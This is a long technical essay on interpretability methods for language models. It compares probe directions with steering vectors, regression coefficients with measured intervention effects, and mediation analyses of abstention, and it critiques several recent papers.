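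Crudu and colleagues work out what happens when the instrument also moves an omitted cause. One unit of the instrument raises the regressor D by π and the omitted cause U by δ. The outcome then rises by τπ + βδ, where τ and β are the effects of D and U. Dividing by π gives

τ + βδ/π.

In the simulation, the true effect was 2 but the estimates centred on 2.8. The covariance between the instrument and the regression error centred on zero, so it did not reveal this bias.

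Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to choose between two words in a prompt to the toy network, and one word raises A by 1 and B by 0.9 relative to the other. Two-stage least squares would then estimate A's effect as 0 + 2 × 0.9/1 = 1.8, the same wrong answer as the original regression. A weaker instrument can produce a larger error, since the estimate would be 18 if the word raised A by only 0.1 and still raised B by 0.9.

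Choosing the word by coin flip makes the choice random, but it doesn't ensure exclusion, the condition that the word affects the output only through the feature being studied. A new word changes the residual stream, which feeds into every later layer, so many activations change at once. Replacing "Turkey" with "France" changes more than a language feature, and each of the other changes can affect the output without passing through that feature.

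More edits can help if the researcher knows all the routes. Suppose another pair of words raises A by 1 and B by 0.4, and so raises the output by 0.8. If a and b are the effects of raising A and B by 1, the two edits give a + 0.9b = 1.8 and a + 0.4b = 0.8, and the only solution is a = 0 and b = 2. For a real layer, the researcher would need at least as many independent edits as there are activations that carry the change, and the response would also have to be close to linear.

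*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) tries a related approach with image classifiers. Its instrument is the change in a layer's features when someone alters an image to fool the network. To support exclusion, the paper feeds this change alone through the remaining layers and reports 0% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for the full features, in one network trained on photographs of house numbers. But a classifier that always answered with the same digit would sometimes be right, so a score of zero suggests that the change pushes the output away from the correct digit. That is evidence that the change carries information about the output. Exclusion also requires that the altered image affect the output only through the features under study, which the test doesn't check.

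## Does the direction that best detects a concept also change the output most?

Researchers often reuse a probe's weights for steering. For example, they might add the weight vector of a probe for harmful prompts to the activations to try to make the model refuse. But fitting such a probe doesn't involve the later layers, which determine how an edit changes the output.

### What a least-squares probe computes

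Let h be the activation vector at one layer and token position, and let y be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The probe gives each prompt the score w·h, with one weight per activation. Write Δμ for the average of h on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, Σ for the covariance of h among prompts with the same label (averaged over the two classes), and π for the share of harmful prompts. The total covariance of h combines the variation within the classes with the gap between them:

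Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π) Δμ Δμᵀ.

Least squares with an intercept picks the w for which Σₕw equals the covariance between h and y, which is π(1 − π)Δμ. Trying w = Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

ΣₕΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ + π(1 − π) Δμ (ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) = kΔμ,

where k is a single number, 1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ. So Σ⁻¹Δμ satisfies the condition up to scale, and the least-squares probe points along it. Logistic regression, a more common kind of probe, has the same direction in the population if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

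The same algebra is a special case of a result from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that multiplying a linear decoder's weights by the total covariance of the recordings gives an activation pattern. This pattern describes how the recorded signals vary with what the decoder detects. For the probe above, it is Δμ, up to scale.

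### Weights that cancel noise

The weights and the pattern can look very different. Suppose a layer has two activations,

J = y + n + e₁ and K = n + e₂,

where n is something unrelated to harm, such as the length of the prompt. It has variance 1, while e₁ and e₂ are separate disturbances with variance 0.1. K has the same average in both classes, so Δμ is (1, 0). But Σ⁻¹Δμ is proportional to (1.1, −1). K gets a large negative weight because it shows how much of J comes from prompt length, and subtracting it leaves a clearer signal of harm.

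The subtraction improves detection a great deal. A standard measure of detection is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. If all the disturbances are normally distributed, J alone has an AUROC of 0.75 and the probe has 0.95. Multiplying the probe's weights by the total covariance removes K again. When half the prompts are harmful, this changes (1.1, −1) to (0.485, 0).

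Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. A large weight on K would mislead the surgeon, but it is useful in a device that reads a paralysed patient's intentions, which mainly needs to detect them accurately. *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* converts its decoders of brain recordings because their weights might only cancel irrelevant correlations in the signal.

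The pattern is still an association, however. A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, and Δμ includes every activation whose average differs between the classes, whether or not later layers use it. The effect of pushing h by one unit along either vector depends on the rest of the network:

| Later layers compute | Effect of a push along Δμ | Effect of a push along the probe |
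|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.74 |
| J + K | 1 | 0.07 |
| J − K | 1 | 1.41 |
| K | 0 | −0.67 |

The probe is the same in all four networks because their activations and labels are the same. Steering along the probe direction has almost no effect in the second network, works better than steering along the mean difference in the third, and moves the output the wrong way in the fourth.

### When the regression predicts the model's own output

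Regressing the output on the layer's activations can distinguish these four networks. If the later layers compute Y = g·h plus a constant, then g is the gradient and the covariance between h and Y is Σₕg, so least squares returns Σₕ⁻¹Σₕg = g. For the four networks, the weights on J and K are (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1). The gradient is also the direction in which an edit of a given length raises the output most. As with any regression on a full layer, least squares recovers g only if the linear model is correct, the regression includes every activation that the later layers use, and those activations vary independently enough.

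Converting weights to patterns would be a mistake here. Multiplying g by Σₕ gives each activation's covariance with the output, which brings the confounding back. In the toy network where Y = 2·B, if A and v both have variance 1, the correct weights of 0 on A and 2 on B become 1.8 and 3.62, so A again appears to affect Y even though the network doesn't use it.

The source of the label therefore matters more than the fact that it is binary. Suppose the activations h are jointly normal and the model refuses whenever g·h passes some threshold. A least-squares probe trained on whether the model refused still points along g, but one trained on whether a person judged the prompt harmful may point in a different direction.

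### The case for a link

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models encode concepts as directions in activation space. If it is right, one might expect the same direction to both detect a concept and change it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) used pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", to work out when the directions for detecting and changing a concept are related. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they unified three versions of the hypothesis: the differences between such pairs share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

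Their argument relies on causal separability. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other, as a word's language can change without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues then look for a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. If a matrix M defines that product, then

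steering direction = M × probing direction.

They estimate M by inverting the covariance of the vectors in the network's final matrix, which holds one vector for each vocabulary token. Adding the resulting steering vector raises the chosen concept and leaves separable concepts unchanged. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) calls this an ideal setting, in which steering would have no unintended effects.

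This link is real, but it doesn't justify adding an ordinary probe's weights to an activation. The probing direction in the theory measures the model's logit for "queen" relative to "king" at the last layer, where the logits are linear in the activations. It is therefore a gradient of the output, whereas an ordinary probe detects a property that someone has assigned to the input. Even with the right probing direction, the researcher has to multiply it by M before steering. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) says the causal inner product gives probing and steering directions a clear causal interpretation. That claim is reasonable for the directions in the theory but too strong for a probe trained on labels at a middle layer.

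Haufe's conversion also multiplies a detector by a matrix to get a direction of change, but its matrix is the covariance of the activations. That covariance depends on the prompts in the dataset, while M depends on the network's output vocabulary, so the two conversions may give different directions.

### Moving from the probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best detector is also the best steering vector in ordinary coordinates. They used three language models from different families, with 8, 9 and 12 billion parameters, and built a continuous range of directions,

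w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that adjusts for the covariance, like the probe above. A very large λ gives the mean difference. Some positive λ was necessary anyway, because they had fewer examples than activations and Σ then has no inverse.

A stronger edit usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison has to hold strength fixed. Sadeghi and Becker measured strength by how much an edit changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences, and compared all directions at the same strength. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in how far the model favoured a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the odds of positive words against negative ones after a restaurant or shop review.

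At the main layer, the best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. However, steering along the mean difference tended to change the output more. For truthfulness, a direction near the best detector had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. Across ten depths, three models and two concepts, the strongest steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were in 59 of 60 cases. In four of those 59, the range of near-best steering directions overlapped with the range of near-best detectors.

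A simple calculation accounts for much of this. The calculation assumes that only the part of an edit along Δμ changes the behaviour. The probe-like directions had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with Δμ, so at most about half of each push went in that direction, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3–1.5 times as hard as those along Δμ itself. For truthfulness in Llama, this predicts 38% of the mean difference's effect, compared with a measured 21%. Across the whole range of directions, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91–1.00.

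The sentiment results were less stable. At first, the best detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better. But much of this apparent agreement between detecting and steering came from using different texts. The probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and an added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both, the effect of the direction that had been near the best detector fell from 76–100% of the mean difference's effect to 22–54%. The advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in two models and shrank from 56% to 31% in the third.

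The mean difference also didn't always steer better than the probe, despite the count of 59. With matched texts, a probe-like direction changed Gemma's preference for true answers 30% more than the mean difference did, because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. Even so, the best steering directions were further along the range than the best detectors. For a third concept, whether the model lacked a correct answer, probes steered 73–100% as strongly as the mean difference.

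These experiments cover few concepts, and the shifts in preference they measured may be too small to change an answer. They are still good evidence against choosing a steering vector by its detection score alone. They don't show that the mean difference is the best possible edit, because every direction tested was computed from Σ and Δμ, and none used the gradient.

### Three factors behind a direction's effect

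Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, started from the output instead. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens associated with it. Suppose an edit changes the logits by Δz. To first order, the probability of token i then changes by

pᵢ × (Δzᵢ − the average of Δz),

where the average weights each token by its probability. Let r be 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Δz, which is a product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

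effect ≈ SD(Δz) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Δz).

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

- Capacity is how much the edit changes the logits relative to one another. An edit that later layers ignore has none.
- Responsiveness depends on the prompt. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is a half and about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand.
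- Alignment is whether the changes favour the concept's tokens over others. It can be negative.

The formula follows from algebra, but edits of a realistic size might not match it. Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four models by steering along mean differences and comparing cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, the edit made the concept less likely.

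Labels are a poor guide to how much a direction can change the output. The models were sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of their dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity to change the output than probes of the same length, so some of the structure that helps a probe detect a concept lies in directions that hardly affect the later layers.

To correct this, Shafran and Geva used gradients to find the 128 directions with the most capacity, on average, over their training examples, and trained probes that could use only those directions. These "causal probes" classified examples with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. But they steered much better, with median improvements from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma on a score that combined expressing the concept with writing fluently. They often steered about as well as the mean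 difference, so the restriction mainly removed a disadvantage of probes. The improvement came from measuring how the output responds to edits, which the labels don't contain.

No fixed vector can have the most effect on the output in every context. When Shafran and Geva calculated the most effective direction for the same concept in different contexts, the cosine similarity between the directions was below 0.2 in most models. A direction taken from one context kept at most 40% of the best possible alignment in another. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", pushing towards "green" at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the estimated effect of the same push at the end of the prompt, even though the end was the more sensitive position.

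Whether steering works also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe that classified examples with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering along the mean difference at early layers did nothing. A better predictor was how often the top token was the right answer when the network's final output matrix was applied directly to a middle layer. Across 24 concepts, the rank correlation between this accuracy and the best steering effect was 0.86–0.91 in five models. Part of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures, and without them it was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

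### Readable errors that steering did not correct

Steering can also change the output a great deal without changing it in the intended way. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak signal, because always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%. (The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the results section puts that figure at 62.3%.)

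Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model towards correct answers, using probe weights, mean differences and combinations of several directions or layers. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Pushing along a direction shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Across questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002, so steering was no more likely to help when the probe was more confident.

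In the readouts Liu repeated, 38–56% of answers changed, so the edits did reach the output. The same code also increased refusals when Liu applied it to a refusal direction. The error direction was also relevant to the model's reasoning, since removing the mean-difference version of it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing random directions, tested on a smaller set of questions, made little difference on average. Liu suggests that the signal overlaps with activity the model needs to answer correctly, though the direction could also be part of that activity. A small neural network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so a fixed vector may have been too simple an edit. Because Liu's test used a weak probe and one kind of task, the near-zero correlation doesn't establish whether confident probes predict successful steering elsewhere.

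The correctness probe was still useful for prediction. Accuracy was 72.3% on the 60% of answers it scored as most reliable, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports both a regression and an intervention on Gemma 3 4B's gambling decisions, so the two results can be compared directly. People tend to take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, and Walsh and Barkett found a direction in the model that distinguished these situations in prompts. They then regressed the model's wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, on the strength of that direction. Each additional standard deviation of strength was associated with a wager 84.44 francs larger. When they controlled for prompt features such as topic and the amount at stake, the difference fell to 5.21 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

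The steering results were consistent with the smaller number. Pushes towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but a push in the opposite direction also raised it, by 12 francs, and the median change was zero every time. This is limited evidence, because the edits may not have changed how the model interpreted the situation. In a separate check with a slightly different version of the direction, a strong push raised the share of scenarios that the model classified as settled from 14% to only 20%.

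## Do features that predict the output change it when they are altered?

Walsh and Barkett compared a regression with an intervention for one direction in one model, which is too little to show how often the two agree. Other researchers have related a model's outputs to many internal features and then altered those features, often with random features as a control.

### Coefficients against measured effects

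Guo and colleagues compared predicted and measured effects in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. For each SAE feature, they measured how far the activation at the prompt's last token pointed along the feature's direction, and regressed the log-probability of the answer on that score. The coefficient predicts how much the output will change for any edit along that direction. They then made small edits along the same directions and measured the actual change.

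For the ten features with the largest coefficients on each task, the output's typical response to altering the feature was between 1/400 and 1/130 of the coefficient, depending on the model. The average gradient along the feature's direction matched the response almost exactly. Guo and colleagues worked within groups of three to eleven prompts, which made the coefficients noisy, but they reached the same conclusion after checking for sampling noise.

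They also prove that the gap splits exactly into three parts:

change implied by the coefficient − effect implied by the gradient = s + c − e.

The term s is the difference between the slope of a line fitted across prompts and the average gradient, which can arise when the output is a curved function of the activations. The term c is a form of omitted-variable bias that arises because prompts with a higher score also differ in activations that the edit does not change. The term e is the covariance between the edit and the gradient across prompts. It is zero for a fixed steering vector but not for ablation, which removes more on some prompts than on others. For steering with features chosen by an importance score, s was typically 58–92% of the size of the coefficient, and c was 41–59%.

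When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the coefficient predicted the right sign for only 17–35% of the nonzero effects, compared with 91–97% for the gradient. The comparison puts the coefficient at a disadvantage because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In three of the models, the coefficient implied almost no change for about a third of the features, while the gradient implied a larger one. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last token, which was the only position the regression used, but the ablation also removed them at earlier positions. Such cases were rare in Llama, and the coefficient still predicted only 35% of the signs correctly, though this figure comes from just 23 task-feature pairs.

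A researcher who wants only a shortlist of features can use coefficients of the wrong size if they rank the features correctly. In 28 comparisons, the feature with the largest coefficient had the strongest steering response once, while the feature with the largest gradient had it 16 times. But every feature compared had already passed a statistical test of importance, so these results don't show whether the shortlist was better than a random selection of features.

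### Selected features against random ones

Nourbakhsh and colleagues included random features in their study of errors by Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets, which covered subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions. They used logistic regression with a lasso penalty to predict whether the model's answer was wrong, and ridge regression to predict the margin, here the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. They fitted both separately to SAE features from different parts of the prompt.

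At the final prompt token, the features distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.72, and predicted three related targets with average AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.74. The margin was harder to predict, with a median R² of 0.12.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then altered 55 selected features one at a time, each on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They set the feature to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were also active on the test prompts.

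| Part of the prompt | AUROC for wrong answers | Average size of margin change, selected features | Same, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.57 | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Answer options | 0.66 | 0.216 | 0.159 |
| Final token | 0.72 | 0.154 | 0.237 |

Prediction was best at the final token, where editing the selected features moved the margin less than editing random ones. Each AUROC figure comes from a regression on up to 1,000 features, so it measures how well the features at that position predict the output together, not how well the 55 selected features do. Even so, predictive accuracy was a poor guide to where an edit would have an unusual effect.

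Across the question and the options, altering the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random features. It also corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero. But after Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edit, the length of the text and other differences, the selected features had a clear advantage in margin only at the options.

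The threefold difference in corrections is also based on very few cases. Editing the selected features corrected 35 wrong answers but made 36 right answers wrong. The average margin hardly moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. The selected features therefore had somewhat more influence on the answer, but could not be used to correct errors.

The regressions were not the only evidence used to find features with that influence. After ranking features by their coefficients, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also checked whether each feature's direction pointed towards the logit of the right answer or the wrong one. This check uses the network's output weights, so it provides information about effects that a regression on activations does not.

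### Features that track the format

A feature can predict wrong answers on a multiple-choice test because it responds to the test's layout. For example, if a model often fails when the right answer is C, a feature that is active on those questions will predict errors even if it has nothing to do with the subject being tested.

To screen for this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the prompt template and the order of the answers, and gave each feature four scores:

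- how much its strength depended on the letter of the right answer, for the same question and template;
- how much it depended on the template, for the same question and answer order;
- how much it varied when only the answer order changed;
- how closely it followed the topic, length or wording of the text.

They converted each of a feature's four scores to a percentile among the features in that setting and used the highest as the feature's risk. Features with a risk above 0.80 failed. Of 81,304 candidates from the usable parts of the prompt, 2,205 passed this screen and several others, including one that required evidence from at least two datasets.

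They applied the screen to an adapted version of HalluSAE, another method for finding features that predict errors. Of the 711 features its classifier used, 95.5% failed in every setting where the classifier relied on them. Because the screen uses percentiles, many features would fail even if all of them were clean. If the four percentiles were independent, a feature would pass with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so 59% would fail by chance, which is still far below the observed 95.5%.

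HalluSAE's features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but random sets of features reached 0.761. Much of a model's internal activity correlates with its errors, so good predictions do little to single out particular features.

A feature that fails the screen can still affect the output. Edits to HalluSAE's features at the final token moved the margin by 1.76, about eleven times as much as edits to the selected features, though they did not correct detectably more answers. HalluSAE's features were typically active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected ones, so the two sets are very different kinds of features. Failing the screen is evidence against calling HalluSAE's features "error features", but the interventions show that they strongly influence the logits.

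### Features that detect and features that promote

A feature can also predict the output well because it detects something in the prompt, even if it contributes little to the next token. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured detection and promotion separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They applied the network's final output matrix to a feature's direction to find the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if no later layers changed its effect. The input score, which measures detection, is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.

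For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and calculated

(1 − r/V) × p,

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. They subtracted the same quantity from an ordinary run. The output score is therefore a small intervention test, whereas the input score uses only activations and weights.

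In Gemma-2 2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, while features in the last third tended to have high output scores. One layer-8 feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

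Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score predicts successful steering. When they kept only the highest-scoring features, the average number of promoted tokens in each generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

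A better test came from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The paper reports an improvement of two to three times, but it compares the filtered scores with lower ones from the original benchmark study. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs, the filtered average was 1.9 times as high at the first layer and 1.2 times as high at the second. The filter also drops weak features without replacing them, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts. The output score is still useful for identifying, from a single run, which features are likely to steer well.

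### Screening by correlation, then by intervention

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) selected SAE features first by correlation and then by intervention. They recorded the features while a model generated answers, calculated each feature's correlation with success on the task, and took the feature with the highest positive correlation from each layer. They then steered the model with these features, setting the strength of each to its average activation on successful answers. In one version, they kept only the features that improved performance on validation data.

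The share of features that passed this test varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 features passed for refusing harmful requests and 24 of 31 for MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Only 5 of 31 passed for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. Every feature tested was the best-correlated one in its layer, so a high correlation gave little indication of whether steering would help on a new task.

Steering with the unpruned set raised Gemma-2 2B's accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5%. To check whether this came from better formatting, Cho and colleagues removed the 11 features related to punctuation, code and layout. Steering with the remaining 14 kept 89% of the improvement.

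As controls, they repeated the procedure with random features and with shuffled success labels. Accuracy fell to about 6% in both cases. They describe this as close to chance, but guessing among four options would score 25%, so these edits probably stopped the model from giving readable answers. The controls show that selection by correlation avoided very harmful edits. They are weaker evidence about the 3.3-point improvement, because they don't show the effect of random edits mild enough to leave the model working.

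Features with negative correlations were much less useful. If the coefficients measured causal effects, lowering a feature with a negative coefficient should help as much as raising one with a positive coefficient. When Cho and colleagues subtracted such features at every layer, accuracy fell from 14.0% to 0.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 75% to 12% on one bias test. They conclude that negative features consistently make performance worse, but scores on four of the seven tasks rose slightly. The large drops probably occurred because an SAE feature can't go below zero, so subtracting its direction on a prompt where it is already inactive removes nothing and adds a disturbance.

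These results support using coefficients to decide which features to test first, especially when a dictionary has a million features and each test takes a lot of compute. When the gradient is available, it is usually a better first screen. Guo and colleagues found that, in every combination of model and task, ablating sets of features chosen by gradient changed the output more than ablating sets chosen by correlation or coefficient. Screening by coefficient can also miss important features, because omitted-variable bias can cancel a real effect.

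### Confidence and the decision not to answer

Regression and intervention results agree most clearly on when a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions of Gemma 3 27B, each with four options. They measured the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen answer, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

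Lower confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. In a logistic regression that also included question difficulty, a 0.1 rise in confidence was associated with about 43% lower odds of abstaining. The regressions for GPT-4o and two other models gave similar results.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes Gemma's decision to answer or abstain. They computed a steering vector as the difference between the model's average activations in 25 runs where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining and in 25 runs where the two were close. They then added this vector, or its opposite, in layers 30 to 40 on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

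Both changes were large and had the sign that the regression predicted. The high-confidence push made the model answer more questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7%, compared with 59.2% under the low-confidence push.

However, the regression and the intervention used different variables. The regression used the model's confidence in runs where it couldn't abstain. The steering vector came from runs where it could, and these were sorted partly by the probability of abstaining. The vector may therefore represent a preference for the abstention option as well as confidence in the answer. Steering with a vector built only from the runs without that option would have been a stronger test.

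### What the mediation analysis assumes

Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to argue that steering works mainly by changing confidence. They measured two possible routes from steering to abstention. The first is the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining, which they call confidence redistribution. The second is a change in the rule that turns a given confidence into a decision. They estimated how much steering changes each mediator (a) and how much each mediator changes the log-odds of abstaining (b), and multiplied the two:

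| Route | Estimated effect on the log-odds | Reported share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence redistribution | −0.55 | 67% |
| Change in the decision rule | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither (direct effect) | −0.32 | – |
| Total effect of steering | −0.82 | |

The first three effects add up to −1.09 instead of −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues explain that effects in a logistic model don't add up exactly. The 67% and 26% are therefore not shares of a whole.

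A more serious problem is that the first mediator is almost the outcome itself. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than each of the other four. An edit can change that decision only by changing the gap between the best answer and abstaining, which is what the mediator measures. If an edit raised the logit of the fifth option but left everything the model computes about its own certainty unchanged, the probability of abstaining would rise, the other probabilities would fall, and the analysis would count this as confidence redistribution. The second mediator has a similar problem because its value comes from curves fitted to the abstentions it is supposed to explain.

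The analysis also assumes, as Kumaran and colleagues state, that nothing unmeasured confounds steering and abstention, and that steering changes confidence before confidence changes the decision. The first assumption holds because they set the steering strength themselves. But they did not set the mediators, so other activations that the steering vector changes could affect both the measured confidence and the decision. Comparing each question with itself removes stable differences between questions, and controlling for difficulty raised the first share slightly, to 71%. Neither step rules out a confounder that the steering itself creates.

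Patching would give better evidence about whether steering works through confidence. A researcher could steer the model while holding a proposed confidence representation at its unsteered value, and see how much of the effect disappeared. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the effect of an intervention supports a claim about that intervention, but that explaining the unmodified computation takes more evidence. The fall from 66.5% to 7.0% is strong evidence that the vector controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the model's abstention ordinarily depends on its confidence.

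### When altering a feature does nothing

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to find "hallucination neurons", which predict false answers. Using fewer than 0.1% of neurons, it detected false answers to trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy in six models, compared with 56–68% using the same number of random neurons. Multiplying the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 generally made the models more compliant as the factor rose. For example, they accepted more false premises and followed more harmful instructions.

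*H-Neurons* therefore used one outcome to choose the neurons and others to test them. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) measured hallucination itself in three models and found that setting such neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.0019, which was not statistically significant. But *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that suppressing such neurons changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. Whether this kind of neuron seems causal can thus depend on the outcome measured, the models and the questions.

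When several neurons are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and give the others a coefficient of zero. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports that the selected neurons were representatives of such groups. If the omitted neurons have the same effect on the output, switching off the representative may change the output little, so a null result could reflect redundancy.

The edit may also be the wrong size or in the wrong place. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated some of Anthropic's steering experiments on Llama 3.1 and found that the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. If a feature acts at the word "Turkey", editing it only at the end of the prompt may have no effect. Ablating a feature on prompts where it is already inactive can't change anything.

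Whether the answer changes is also a crude measure of an edit's effect, because it misses small shifts in the margin. If a wrong answer leads by 1 logit, an edit that moves the margin by 0.187 won't correct it, but six such edits in the same direction would if their effects added up. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, editing the single best feature raised MMLU accuracy by 0.8 points, while editing one feature from each layer raised it by 3.3 points. Averages can also hide effects. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' edits moved individual margins in both directions, so the mean change was near zero.

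A null result is more informative when the researcher tests edits at several strengths and positions and reports a confidence interval. A narrow interval rules out a large average effect for those edits on those prompts. To conclude that the model doesn't use the feature at all, the researcher would also have to rule out effects on other outputs, effects that cancel across prompts, and effects that appear only when other features change too.

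## Can one component's effect be separated from the rest of the network?

An edit can have little effect because another component makes up for it. In the earlier network that outputs the larger of B and C, both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching B's clean value into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, but patching its corrupted value into the clean run leaves the output at 1, because C is still 1. The effect of patching B depends on the value of C, so no single number describes it.

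### Four runs

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* separates these effects with four runs. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, and M(a) the activation of a component M on the clean prompt. The runs are

- Y(a), the clean run;
- Y(a′), the corrupted run;
- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with M's corrupted activation copied in;
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with M's clean activation copied in.

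Mediation analysis divides a causal effect among the routes it takes, and it has names for four comparisons between them. The last three columns of the table give the values of these comparisons when M is B and the output is the maximum, product or sum of B and C.

| Effect | Definition | Larger | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Natural indirect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
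| Pure indirect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure direct | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The indirect effects go from the prompt to the output through M, and the direct effect goes around it. The interaction is what remains of the total after subtracting the two pure effects:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

Adding the pure indirect effect, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), cancels two of these terms and leaves Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). Therefore

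natural effect = pure effect + INT.

The interaction is −1 for the larger of the two, +1 for the product and 0 for the sum.

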